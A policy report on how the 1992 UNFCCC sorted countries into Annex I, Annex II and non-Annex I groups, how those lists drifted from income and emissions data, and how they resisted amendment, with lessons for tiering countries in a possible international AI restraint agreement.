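# The fixed country lists of the 1992 climate treaty and the design of country tiers in an AI restraint agreement

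## The 1992 climate treaty's country lists and why an AI agreement might sort countries too

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the founding treaty of international climate policy. Governments adopted it in New York on 9 May 1992, 155 countries signed it at the Rio Earth Summit that June, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. Membership is close to universal, and *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019) counts 197 parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both build on the convention.

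The 1992 climate treaty divides its members into groups with different duties. Annex I lists the developed countries and former communist economies that took on heavier duties to cut emissions. Annex II lists the members of Annex I that must also pay for climate action in developing countries. Every other party is "non-Annex I". The lists have barely changed since 1992, while China, South Korea, the Gulf states and others have grown rich and their emissions have risen. This history is relevant to any agreement among governments to limit advanced artificial intelligence. Countries differ enormously in what they can do with AI, so an agreement covering all countries would probably have to give them different duties too.

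### A shared duty in different amounts

The grouping rests on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to protect the climate, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capabilities. Under Article 3 of the treaty, parties should act "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and "the developed country Parties should take the lead" (United Nations, 1992).

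The parties explained in the preamble that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per head in developing countries were still fairly low. They also wrote that the developing countries' share of the total "will grow to meet their social and development needs". Yet, as Depledge points out, they included no provision for graduation, which would move a country out of the group with lighter duties once it grew richer or emitted more.

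Governments never settled what the principle measures. According to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a short history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), they agreed that developed countries should lead but not on whether the reason was historical responsibility, stronger capability, or both. A country's capability can change within a decade or two of fast growth. Responsibility for past emissions builds up over more than a century, so a country can become rich long before its share of that responsibility matches that of the older industrial powers. Because the parties left the question open, they had no agreed test for when a country belonged in a different group.

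### What each group owes

Article 4.1 requires every party to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, draw up national programmes to limit them and to adapt to climate change, and cooperate on technology, research and education. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting at which member states take decisions. Governments may take their own development priorities and circumstances into account, which gives them considerable freedom to decide how much to do.

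Annex I countries have further duties under Article 4.2. They must adopt policies to limit their emissions and report in detail on those policies and on the emissions they expect to result. They also agreed to aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The deadline and the baseline appear in separate subparagraphs, and Depledge describes broad agreement that the wording amounts to a "soft" target with no binding force. The target was soft because the United States had accepted the need for a treaty but would not bind itself to any reduction (UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, 2009).

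As a group, the Annex I countries met the aim, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below 1990 levels. This was largely because the economies of the former communist countries collapsed in the 1990s, which cut their emissions enough to offset increases in many of the other countries.

Article 4.3 requires Annex II countries to pay the "agreed full costs" of the reports that developing countries prepare under the treaty. For developing countries' climate measures, they must pay the "agreed full incremental costs", which means only the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a coal plant would cost $100 million and a wind farm with the same output $130 million, the donors would pay $30 million. Annex II countries must also help the most vulnerable developing countries meet the costs of adaptation, and must promote the transfer of clean technology. Article 4 sets no amount for any single donor.

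Non-Annex I parties are all the parties not listed in Annex I. The treaty neither lists nor defines developing countries, so in practice officials treat every party outside Annex I as developing and therefore eligible for climate finance. UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, a page on the treaty secretariat's website, describes the group slightly more cautiously, as "mostly developing countries". These parties have the general duties and lighter reporting requirements, but no emissions aim. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their general duties depends on whether developed countries deliver money and technology, and economic development and the eradication of poverty remain their "first and overriding priorities". A country that moved from this group into Annex I would therefore take on an emissions aim and give up its claim on climate finance.

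The treaty also gives a smaller category, the least developed countries, special consideration on funding and technology. The parties identify these countries using the UN's official list, which the UN Committee for Development Policy maintains outside the climate talks.

### How the drafters chose the names

Most of the countries in Annex I were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of advanced market economies. The drafters put the countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992 in both Annex I and Annex II. They added countries "undergoing the process of transition to a market economy" to Annex I alone, meaning the former communist states of Central and Eastern Europe and part of the former Soviet Union.

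Annex I originally had 36 entries: the 24 OECD members, the European Economic Community (the forerunner of the European Union) and 11 economies in transition. This count comes from the United Nations (1992) edition of the annexes, which marks every later change, after removing the additions and restoring Czechoslovakia. Annex I now has 43 entries, and Annex II has 24. Belarus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine are in Annex I, but the other nine former Soviet republics are not. Depledge describes the chosen states as the most economically developed of the group, but the treaty has no written test of that.

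The treaty also has no income or emissions threshold for other countries. Negotiators could have used other methods, including GDP, historical emissions and emissions per head. According to Depledge, they chose OECD membership largely because it was simple and fairly unambiguous, and because it spared governments the awkward job of judging whether a given country was developed. The treaty's name for the group, "developed country Parties and other Parties included in Annex I", reflects this sensitivity. The words "other Parties" were meant for some of the poorer Central and Eastern European states, which did not regard themselves as developed.

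The shortcut was a good rough proxy. *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* (Lemmet, 2026), a paper by a former French ambassador for the environment, puts the Annex I countries at 72% of world GDP and 61% of world greenhouse gas emissions in 1990. But some countries fit badly from the start. Turkey was placed in both annexes because it belonged to the OECD, although its income and emissions per head were well below the OECD average. Some oil exporters outside Annex I could receive climate finance even though their GDP per head was already higher than that of some countries that had to provide it. A written income threshold would have exposed both anomalies in 1992.

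Negotiators had little time or reason to insist on one. More than 140 countries negotiated the whole treaty in under 17 months to meet a deadline fixed by the Rio summit. Castro and Kammerer (2017), in *The politicization of the climate*, judge that the division was then important as a concept but had few real consequences. It came to matter more five years later, when governments wrote binding emission targets into the Kyoto Protocol and gave them to almost exactly the countries in Annex I. By 2009 the categories had become the "political and procedural cornerstone" of the climate regime, in the words of Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*. This sequence may be the most useful part of the history for AI, since an AI agreement could also begin with soft commitments. A list of countries that looks harmless in a voluntary text can later determine who takes on binding duties, even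 if nobody has checked whether it suits that purpose.

### Where AI restraint stands in late 2026

In this report, an AI restraint agreement is an agreement between states that limits or slows the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems in existence at a given time. A tier is a group of countries that have the same duties and benefits under an agreement, so the climate treaty's groups are tiers.

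No binding global limit on frontier AI exists, though there are many calls for one or something close to it. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would involve common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued their own "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. At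 the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, by the count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Few institutions exist that could turn this into a treaty. The UN's new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is for exchanging views and evidence, and the General Assembly gave it a non-negotiating format (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Guterres, the most prominent advocate of a framework, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

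In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought together top company executives, who signed a voluntary agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Some places have binding laws, notably the European Union, which has testing requirements for general-purpose AI systems, but these laws fall well short of a worldwide limit.

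### Why duties would differ between countries

AI capability is extremely uneven across countries. Camelli and de Mooij cite 2025 figures from the UN's International Telecommunication Union showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that organisations around the world use for AI work. Japan has four or more computing hubs and India five or more, but over 150 countries have none. The 90% figure counts data centres by the operator's nationality rather than by location, so some may well be in third countries, but the gap is large either way. A duty to open frontier training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) to inspectors would therefore matter a great deal in the United States and China but have almost no effect in a country without a large data centre.

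Only a few countries could reach a single worldwide ceiling on training, but the ceiling would burden the others too, so it would not sort countries by itself. Many of the others want to catch up, and a government that accepts a lasting ceiling gives up the chance of ever matching the leaders. It would also have to pay for reporting and inspection, which burden a small administration more than a large one.

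The other reason for tiers is to win the consent of poorer states, which are unlikely to accept the same burdens as the countries that built frontier AI and have profited from it. The best evidence comes from the climate talks, where developing countries were united in 1992 in demanding that the treaty not hinder their economic development. Castro and Kammerer, reviewing earlier research, describe differential duties as a way to make an ambitious agreement attractive to reluctant states, which might otherwise stay out or bargain everyone down to a weak common standard.

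The evidence on AI is more indirect. Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, 2026). Xinhua reported that Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who hosted the Barbados summit, wanted all countries to have the chance to develop AI, try it out and use it as they choose. Participants at the summit asked for help to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. These statements suggest that many governments would want access to AI in return for restraint, much as developing countries obtained finance and technology under the climate treaty, but they don't amount to a refusal of equal duties.

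Tiers can also lead countries to reject an agreement. The United States backed out of the Kyoto Protocol after President George W. Bush objected that China and other developing countries did not have to cut their emissions and would gain an unfair economic advantage. An AI agreement could face the same complaint, perhaps sooner, because a country can go from no large data centres to several in a few years, much faster than an economy industrialises. Its drafters would need a way to give countries different duties while keeping the categories up to date.

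## How to tell that a country list is out of date: the 1992 lists tested on today's figures

A country list goes out of date when the facts behind it change and the names stay the same. This growing gap between a country's tier and the facts is drift. It sounds easy to spot, but people who argue about the climate lists often have different facts in mind. A test in four steps makes it clearer what they disagree about:

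1. Name the fact that the list was meant to reflect.
2. Choose an indicator for that fact, and a line that separates the groups.
3. Compare the indicator's value at the time of drafting with its latest value.
4. Count the countries on the wrong side of the line in each direction.

Step 1 is already difficult for the 1992 treaty, because its parties did not settle the basis for the heavier duties. The basis could be past emissions, current emissions, emissions per head or capability, which is usually measured by income.

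One could instead repeat the drafters' method and look up who belongs to the OECD. At least six countries outside Annex I have joined since 1992: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico and South Korea. This method would put all six in both annexes today, but it would still miss Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which have never joined.

### Eight countries in 1990 and today

The table below applies the four indicators to eight countries that are hard to place. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database, supplies national totals of fossil CO₂ for 1990 (the nearest year to 1992) and 2024. The per-head figures for 1990, and for Greece and Ukraine in 2024, are EDGAR's totals divided by population. The other 2024 per-head figures come from Open Climate Data, except Singapore's, which is from The Nation's *Thailand ranks 24th among 30 economies for per-capita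 CO₂ emissions*. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) gives shares of emissions since 1850 from two datasets, but the only individual countries it lists are members of the G20 group of large economies. For the three countries in the table that are outside the G20, the last column gives a rough share of fossil CO₂ since 1990, interpolated from EDGAR's totals.

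| Country | Treaty group | World Bank income class, 2026 | Fossil CO₂ per head, 1990 → 2024 (tonnes) | Share of world fossil CO₂, 1990 → 2024 (%) | Share of all greenhouse gases since 1850 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Non-Annex I | Upper-middle | 2 → 8.7 | 10.7 → 33.1 | 12.6–15.1 |
| South Korea | Non-Annex I | High | 6 → 11.3 | 1.1 → 1.5 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Singapore | Non-Annex I | High | 10 → 9.2 | 0.14 → 0.15 | about 0.15 (CO₂ since 1990) |
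| Saudi Arabia | Non-Annex I | High | 11 → 20.4 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.6–0.7 |
| India | Non-Annex I | Lower-middle | 0.7 → 2.2 | 2.7 → 8.0 | 4.9–5.2 |
| Greece | Annex I and II | High | 8 → 5 | 0.3 → 0.1 | about 0.3 (CO₂ since 1990) |
| Ukraine | Annex I | Upper-middle | 15 → 3 | 3.5 → 0.3 | about 1 (CO₂ since 1990) |
| Turkey | Annex I | Upper-middle | 3 → 5.9 | 0.7 → 1.2 | 0.7–0.8 |

Of the measures tested, current emissions have shifted most between the two groups. The countries now in Annex I produced 65.5% of the world's fossil CO₂ in 1990 and 30.5% in 2024, according to summed EDGAR national totals. All other countries' share rose from 31.7% to 66.2%, and international aviation and shipping make up the rest. China accounts for more than half of the increase outside Annex I. Inside Annex I, Ukraine's emissions fell by 85% and Turkey's nearly tripled.

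In 2025, the latest year with figures, China emitted 29.5% of the world's total greenhouse gases, the United States 11.1% and India 8.3%, according to *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026). The drift may be slowing, since China's emissions rose by only 0.1% that year and India's fell slightly, while those of the United States grew by 2.2%, according to *GHG emissions of all world countries* (EDGAR, 2026).

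Measured by emissions per head, however, the list was wrong about South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia from the start, because they were already above the world average in 1990. That average was about 4.3 tonnes of fossil CO₂ in 1990 and is about 4.9 tonnes now, going by the world totals in EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet*. China is the only one of the five non-Annex I countries that has risen above the average since. Turkey has also risen above it, so Annex I fits Turkey better today than it did in 1992.

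Per-head figures also vary between databases. EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* for Saudi Arabia implies 17.7 tonnes per head rather than 20.4, but both figures are more than three times the world average. The same page gives Saudi GDP per head as about $59,800 in 2024, adjusted for local prices, compared with a world average of about $22,000 in 2025.

Critics of the lists often compare Greece with Singapore. In *Developing World Spurning Key U.S. Climate Demand*, Upton (2015) reported from the Paris climate talks that the lists counted Greece as rich while it struggled with debt and forced budget cuts, and counted Singapore as poor although it had one of the world's most stable economies. The comparison is fair on income, but it matters much less for the atmosphere, because each country produces less than 0.2% of the world's fossil CO₂.

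### Half of all emissions since 1850

Defenders of the lists rely most on historical responsibility, an indicator that few people had checked across datasets until recently. Beynon and his co-authors work at or with the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington and London. They collected the main emissions datasets, converted them to common units and added up what each country emitted on its own territory from 1850 to 2024. They then totalled these emissions by treaty group, leaving out international transport.

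Annex I countries account for 49–51% of emissions of all greenhouse gases over the period, and the smaller Annex II group for 36–39%. But in an earlier straw poll of dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, almost everyone put Annex II alone at 60% or higher.

The share depends on what one counts and from when:

| What counts | Annex I share since 1850 | Annex I share since 1990 |
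|---|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases, including land use | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Contribution to the rise in temperature | 46% | 33% |
| CO₂ only, excluding land use | 62% | 46–48% |
| All greenhouse gases, with colonies' emissions assigned to the colonial power | 55–56% | almost no change |

The biggest differences come from land use and the start date. Clearing forests for farmland releases a lot of carbon, much of it outside Annex I, so including land use lowers the rich countries' share. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 70% for CO₂ from land use, against 8% for CO₂ from fossil fuels and industry. Starting the count in 1990 leaves out at least half of all emissions, though these still contribute to warming. Those who prefer that date argue that governments could no longer plead ignorance once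 the IPCC's first report came out that year.

Beynon and colleagues also tested three common objections. One is that colonial powers should answer for emissions in their colonies. Assigning all of the colonies' emissions to the ruling power raises the Annex I share by about five percentage points, and this is an extreme assumption because it leaves the colonies with no responsibility. Another objection is that rich countries have moved their factories abroad and now import the goods. Counting emissions where people consume the goods would add only two or three points, although the data cover only CO₂ since 1990.

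The last objection is that a fair comparison must be per head. The paper calculates cumulative emissions per head for every country and adds up the results within each group. The Annex I share is then lower than its share of total emissions, usually by 10–20 points. This is weak evidence against the lists, because the difference comes mostly from the number of countries in each group. According to the paper, splitting every Annex II country in two would raise that group's share from 19–25% to 32–40% without changing anyone's emissions. Treating each group as a single population is more informative. Since 1850, greenhouse gas emissions have averaged 12.7 tonnes per head each year in Annex I countries and 4.4 tonnes elsewhere.

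The datasets behind the 49–51% figure share much of their primary data and draw on one another, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. I would trust "about half" as a description of all gases, but I wouldn't rely on it for much else. The figure is too low for developed countries to have caused nearly all of climate change, but they could still owe more than others, since they have only 17% of the world's population.

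The gap within the non-Annex I group may matter more for a country list. Nine large emerging economies, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, account for about 30% of all emissions since 1850. More than 100 poorer or more vulnerable countries account for 14–16%, or around 10% if India is excluded. The Center for Global Development's *Not Fit for Purpose*, a shorter account of the same research, calls it "nonsensical" to put these two sets of countries in one category.

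### The case for keeping the old groups

China, India, Brazil and South Africa have defended the split together. In Paris in 2015 their ministers wanted to keep clear distinctions based on wealth, Upton reported, and India's environment minister ruled out any dilution of common but differentiated responsibilities. The US negotiator Todd Stern replied that the 1992 system fixed what was expected of countries no matter how rich they became or how much they emitted.

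Warming depends on the total emissions built up over time, so a ranking by this year's emissions leaves out most of the cause. The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* and Business Standard's *Justice in climate cooperation* both build on this point. It is right for CO₂, which persists for thousands of years and makes up about three-quarters of emissions, but less so for methane, which lasts about a decade. Counting past emissions also doesn't shift responsibility away from every country outside Annex I. The United States has the largest share of emissions since 1850, at 18–20%, and China has the second largest. India's share, at 5%, is larger than Germany's 3–4% if land use is included, though Germany's is larger for fossil CO₂ alone.

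The next claim is that developed countries produced most of the stock of emissions. Governments accepted this in the 1995 Berlin Mandate, which opened the Kyoto negotiations and attributed the largest share of both historical and current emissions to developed countries. Developed countries clearly no longer produce the largest share of current emissions. They still account for most historical emissions of fossil CO₂, but when all greenhouse gases are counted, the historical totals of developed and developing countries are roughly equal.

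The moral argument for using emissions per head is that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, so a country with 1.4 billion people may emit more than a country with 10 million. Beynon and colleagues object with an example in which two countries have equal emissions per head, but one has a million people and the other a billion. If the two countries split a bill equally because their per-head figures match, each person in the small country pays 1,000 times as much as each person in the large one. This is a good argument against using emissions per head to divide a bill, but a much weaker one against using them to sort countries into tiers, because a treaty could use emissions per head to decide who has a duty and total emissions to decide how large it is.

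The anthropologist Jason Hickel quantifies the equal-claim idea by giving every person an equal share of a safe global limit on CO₂ and counting only what each country emitted beyond its share. By this measure, Annex I countries account for 90% of the excess up to 2015. They produced only about half of all emissions, but most other countries had not yet used up their shares. Hickel also noted that China would soon exceed its share. *Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle of equal cumulative emissions per head to 162 countries, but uses it to divide the remaining carbon budget.

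On current emissions per head, India has a strong case and China has little of its case left. Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026) reports that emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025 averaged 6.6 tonnes per head worldwide and 7.1 tonnes in the European Union. China's share of the world total works out at about 11 tonnes per head and India's at about 3. China could have claimed to be a low emitter when the treaty was signed, but it now emits well above the European average per head.

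Poverty is the other main reason for lighter duties. Almost a fifth of China's people still live in poverty, according to Marketplace's *China, the world's second largest economy, considers itself "developing." Why?* (2026). That figure almost certainly uses a poverty line well above the one for extreme poverty, which China's government declared it had ended in 2021. Poverty still supports some allowance for China, and more for India, whose people have much lower incomes. But it gives no reason to treat Singapore or Saudi Arabia as developing countries, or to give China the same duties as Haiti or Bangladesh, as the two-way split does.

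Some Indian writers add that rich countries share the blame for rising emissions in the developing world because they failed to deliver the climate finance they promised. The Wire makes this argument, while conceding that calls for larger developing countries to pay may have some merit given current emissions and economic conditions. Even if the complaint is justified, a broken promise by rich countries doesn't help determine which group South Korea belongs in.

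The defence's main weakness is that its best evidence describes group averages. On average, people outside Annex I are poorer and have emitted less. That is a good reason to give the two groups different duties, but not to keep every country in its 1992 group, because some countries outside Annex I have become richer, or now emit more per person, than some countries in it.

### China, 1% below the high-income line

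Income is the simplest indicator to keep up to date, because the World Bank already classifies economies by income every year. On 1 July it sorts them into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income by gross national income (GNI) per head in the previous calendar year. It converts incomes into dollars with a method that smooths swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds for inflation. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up in July 2026 and none moved down. Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam became upper-middle-income countries, and Togo became lower-middle-income.

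China narrowly stayed in the upper-middle-income group. Its GNI per head was $14,230 in 2025, about 1% below the high-income threshold of $14,375, according to *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's economy grew at a yearly rate of 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so it could well be classed as high-income in July 2027, depending on the exchange rate and how much the threshold rises.

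Ordinary statistical revisions can also be as large as this margin. Jordan, for example, changed class because its statisticians updated their surveys and methods and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

Chinese state media have already prepared a response for when China crosses the World Bank's high-income line. People's Daily Online's *收入跃升背后* (2026) discussed the boundary between "high-income" and "developed" in June, and the Global Times editorial argued in October that the two are different. The editorial points out that the World Bank's class measures only income, not industrial development or public services. Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Uruguay all crossed the line in recent years, yet most people still regard them as developing or emerging economies. China also has wide gaps between regions and between cities and the countryside.

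The distinction is fair, because the World Bank's classes help determine who can get cheap loans and development aid, and nobody designed them to allocate climate duties. China also isn't alone in using the label, since the OECD's aid committee classed it as a developing country too, as two Norwegian researchers note in the South China Morning Post's *Is it time for ‘developing’ China to start funding UN climate aid?*

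The editorial names no level of income, industry or public services at which China would count as developed. It says that "China will always be a member of the developing world" and that those who call it developed want to separate it from its allies in the Global South. Marketplace traces this identity to 1974, when Mao Zedong divided countries into a first, second and third world. China is free to see itself this way, but a political identity can't serve as step 1 of the test, because no measurement could show that it had changed.

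### Which countries are on the wrong side

Step 4 needs a threshold for each indicator. The table uses the World Bank's high-income threshold for income, the world average for emissions per head, and 1% of the world total for the two measures of share.

| Indicator and line | Outside Annex I but above the line | In Annex I but below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Income: high-income class | South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia | Ukraine, Turkey |
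| Fossil CO₂ per head: about 4.9 tonnes | China, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia | Ukraine |
| Share of current fossil CO₂: 1% | China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, India | Greece, Ukraine |
| Share of emissions since 1850: 1% | China, India | Greece, Turkey |

Ukraine's place in the last row is an estimate. It produced about 1% of the world's fossil CO₂ after 1990, and its much higher Soviet-era emissions should put it above the threshold. Greece is only just above the world average per head.

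Each of the eight countries is on the wrong side of the line for two or three of the four indicators. These are hard cases, and Germany and Haiti are on the right side on all four. The results also depend on where the line is drawn. At 2% of current emissions, South Korea and Saudi Arabia would no longer look misplaced.

The worldwide count of misplaced countries also depends on the indicator. Business Standard counts 20 non-Annex I countries in the World Bank's high-income class, while only three Annex I countries (Belarus, Turkey and Ukraine) are below it. By income, nearly all the errors are therefore rich countries with light duties. In 1990, 12 Annex I countries and seven others each emitted more than 1% of the world's fossil CO₂. By 2024, six Annex I countries and ten others did. The other 36 Annex I countries are below 1%, but many of them, such as Luxembourg and Iceland, are there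 because they are small, and few people would say that a rich country should have lighter duties for that reason.

Combining indicators narrows the disagreement somewhat. *Who Should Pay?* (Beynon 2023) ranked possible new climate donors by emissions and income together, varying the start dates and measures. China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico, all outside Annex I, were consistently in the top 20.

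Redrawing the 1992 list on any single indicator would fix the errors in one row of the table and leave errors in the others. Moving Turkey out of Annex I, for instance, would be right on income and wrong on current emissions. A two-way split therefore misplaces some countries whichever indicator is used, and which countries it misplaces depends on the indicator. This lets governments choose the measure that suits them. China can point to income, India to emissions per head and Saudi Arabia to its small share of emissions since 1850. An AI restraint agreement would give governments the same choice if it named the countries in each tier without stating which fact the tier is meant to measure.

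## Why the 1992 lists could not be changed

The 1992 climate treaty has a procedure for changing its lists. Since 1997 governments have used it to add eight European countries to Annex I and to take Turkey out of Annex II. None of these changes was triggered by a country's income or emissions passing a certain level, and none of the large emerging economies has moved.

### What the rules require

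Article 4.2(f) of the UNFCCC called for a review of both lists by 31 December 1998 and set no date for a later one. The COP was to review the available information and make any changes it considered appropriate, but only "with the approval of the Party concerned". South Korea or Saudi Arabia could therefore stay out of Annex I by withholding approval.

Articles 15 and 16 contain the procedure for changing an annex. UNFCCC's *Proposals to amend the lists in annexes I and II*, which the secretariat wrote shortly before the 2001 session, describes it in order:

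1. Any party may propose a change. The secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the session that will decide on it.
2. At that session, the parties must make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If they have exhausted those efforts, they may vote as a last resort. The change then needs three-quarters of the parties that cast a yes or no vote.
4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties. The change takes effect six months later, except for any party that has refused it in writing.

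The right of refusal in step 4 gives a country a second way to stay where it is. The requirement for a country's approval appears only in Article 4.2(f), which concerns the review due by 1998, so on a literal reading a later proposal under Article 16 would not need that approval. But if three-quarters of the parties voted South Korea into Annex I, South Korea could refuse the change within six months and the new list would not apply to it. Other parties can refuse too. If the European Union had refused to let Turkey leave Annex II, Turkey's removal would have applied to every party except the EU.

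On paper, a vote would favour developing countries. The treaty has had 198 parties since the Holy See joined in 2022. One of them, the EU, cannot vote when its members do, which leaves 197 votes. If everyone voted, a change would need 148 votes, so 50 votes against would block it. The 42 states in Annex I would need at least 106 votes from outside the group to add a country. The 155 states outside Annex I could pass a change even if all 42 Annex I states voted against it.

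In practice, the COP works by consensus. Governments have never agreed on a general voting rule. According to UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025), they decided again at the 2024 session to apply their 1996 draft rules of procedure without rule 42, which covers voting. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reported in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that governments also failed in November 2026 to agree on an agenda item about how the COP takes decisions. Article 15 would still allow a vote on an amendment, but when requests from Turkey and Kazakhstan failed to win consensus, the parties postponed the question instead of voting.

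Article 4.2(g) offers a much simpler route for a country that wants heavier duties. Any party outside Annex I may notify the Secretary-General at any time that it intends to be bound by Articles 4.2(a) and (b), which contain the duties to limit emissions and report on them. It needs no one's agreement to do so. But the notice does not add the country to Annex I or oblige it to pay for climate action in other countries.

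### The countries that asked to move

| Decided | Country | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Czech Republic, Slovakia | Replace Czechoslovakia in Annex I | Joined |
| 1997 | Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein, Monaco | Join Annex I | Joined |
| 2000 | Kazakhstan | Join Annex I | No consensus, so it took on the duties by notice |
| 2001 | Turkey | Leave Annex I and Annex II | Left Annex II only |
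| 2009 | Malta | Join Annex I | Joined |
| 2011 | Cyprus | Join Annex I | Joined |

The six additions of 1997 came out of the review required by Article 4.2(f). The parties agreed on them at the Kyoto session that December, and the additions took effect on 13 August 1998. Two of the six, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, only replaced Czechoslovakia, which had split up. The parties classed the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Croatia and Slovenia as economies in transition, which gave them some flexibility in meeting their duties, including in the choice of base year for their emissions. None of the six had to join Annex II, so none had to pay for climate action in developing countries.

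The timing also helped, because governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol at the same session, and countries joining Annex I could negotiate their emission targets alongside everyone else. Croatia, for example, accepted a cut of 5%. Countries that came later had to get onto two lists, because the Kyoto targets are in a separate list, Annex B, with its own amendment procedure.

Malta and Cyprus had joined the European Union in 2004, and EU law already limited their emissions by the time they asked to enter Annex I, so the move placed little extra burden on them. It also gave them the same status as the other EU members, all of which were already in Annex I.

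### Turkey's four years of negotiation

Turkey objected that being listed in both annexes did not fit its economic circumstances, and it stayed out of the treaty. The objection was reasonable, because as a member of Annex II, Turkey would have owed financial help to developing countries, including Saudi Arabia, whose GDP per head in 1992 was about double Turkey's. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), a journal article that reconstructs the dispute from negotiation records, takes this comparison from the legal scholar Dan Bodansky.

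Only parties to the treaty may propose amendments, and Turkey was not a party, so in 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed on its behalf that the COP delete it from both lists. They called it "a medium developed country" with emissions far below the Annex I average. Iran and Kuwait supported the proposal. The EU and Australia objected because they wanted Turkey to show first that it was willing to take on duties under the new protocol. If the proposal had passed, Turkey would have avoided a Kyoto target.

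The EU then widened the argument by demanding that all OECD members accept commitments. This would have included South Korea and Mexico, which had joined the OECD after the drafters made the lists. South Korea replied that its status was different from Turkey's. Mexico rejected any link between membership of an organisation and duties under the treaty, although the drafters had used that link five years earlier. The EU refused to release Turkey until the parties had settled on a possible special arrangement for all three countries.

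Governments then discussed the question at several sessions without settling it. UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001) records consultations by a vice-president of the COP in 1997, a failed attempt in a subsidiary body in June 1998, a decision that November to keep reviewing the matter, and a further round of consultations by the COP president in 1999. Some governments feared that a removal would set a precedent. In 2000 Turkey's environment minister proposed a compromise in which Turkey would leave Annex II but stay in Annex I, with a footnote giving it favourable conditions because it was at an early stage of industrialisation. Delegations asked for more time to consult their governments.

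The parties accepted most of this in Marrakesh on 9 November 2001. They deleted Turkey from Annex II and, in place of the footnote, invited one another to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances", according to UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001). The change took effect on 28 June 2002. The decision refers to Article 4.2(f), whose deadline had passed almost three years earlier. The deadline was therefore not much of an obstacle once a case was open.

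Turkey joined the treaty in 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009. It never received a Kyoto target because it was not a party to the treaty when governments negotiated the targets in 1997. It also received money from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports developing countries, to prepare its first report under the treaty. Turkey was therefore in Annex I with few of the usual burdens. It still asked to leave the annex after 2015, but had not been removed when it hosted the COP in Antalya in November 2026.

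### Kazakhstan's route around the consensus rule

Kazakhstan, by contrast, proposed an amendment in 1999 to add itself to Annex I. The COP president held informal consultations but could not get consensus, and the parties postponed the matter to the next session.

On 20 June 2000, without waiting for a decision on its amendment, Kazakhstan gave notice under Article 4.2(g) that it intended to be bound by the Annex I duties on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol's definition of an Annex I party includes countries that have given this notice, so Kazakhstan gained that status under the protocol without anyone's approval. It withdrew its amendment from the 2000 agenda but asked to have it put back for 2001. Kazakhstan was never added to the list and remains a non-Annex I party under the 1992 treaty.

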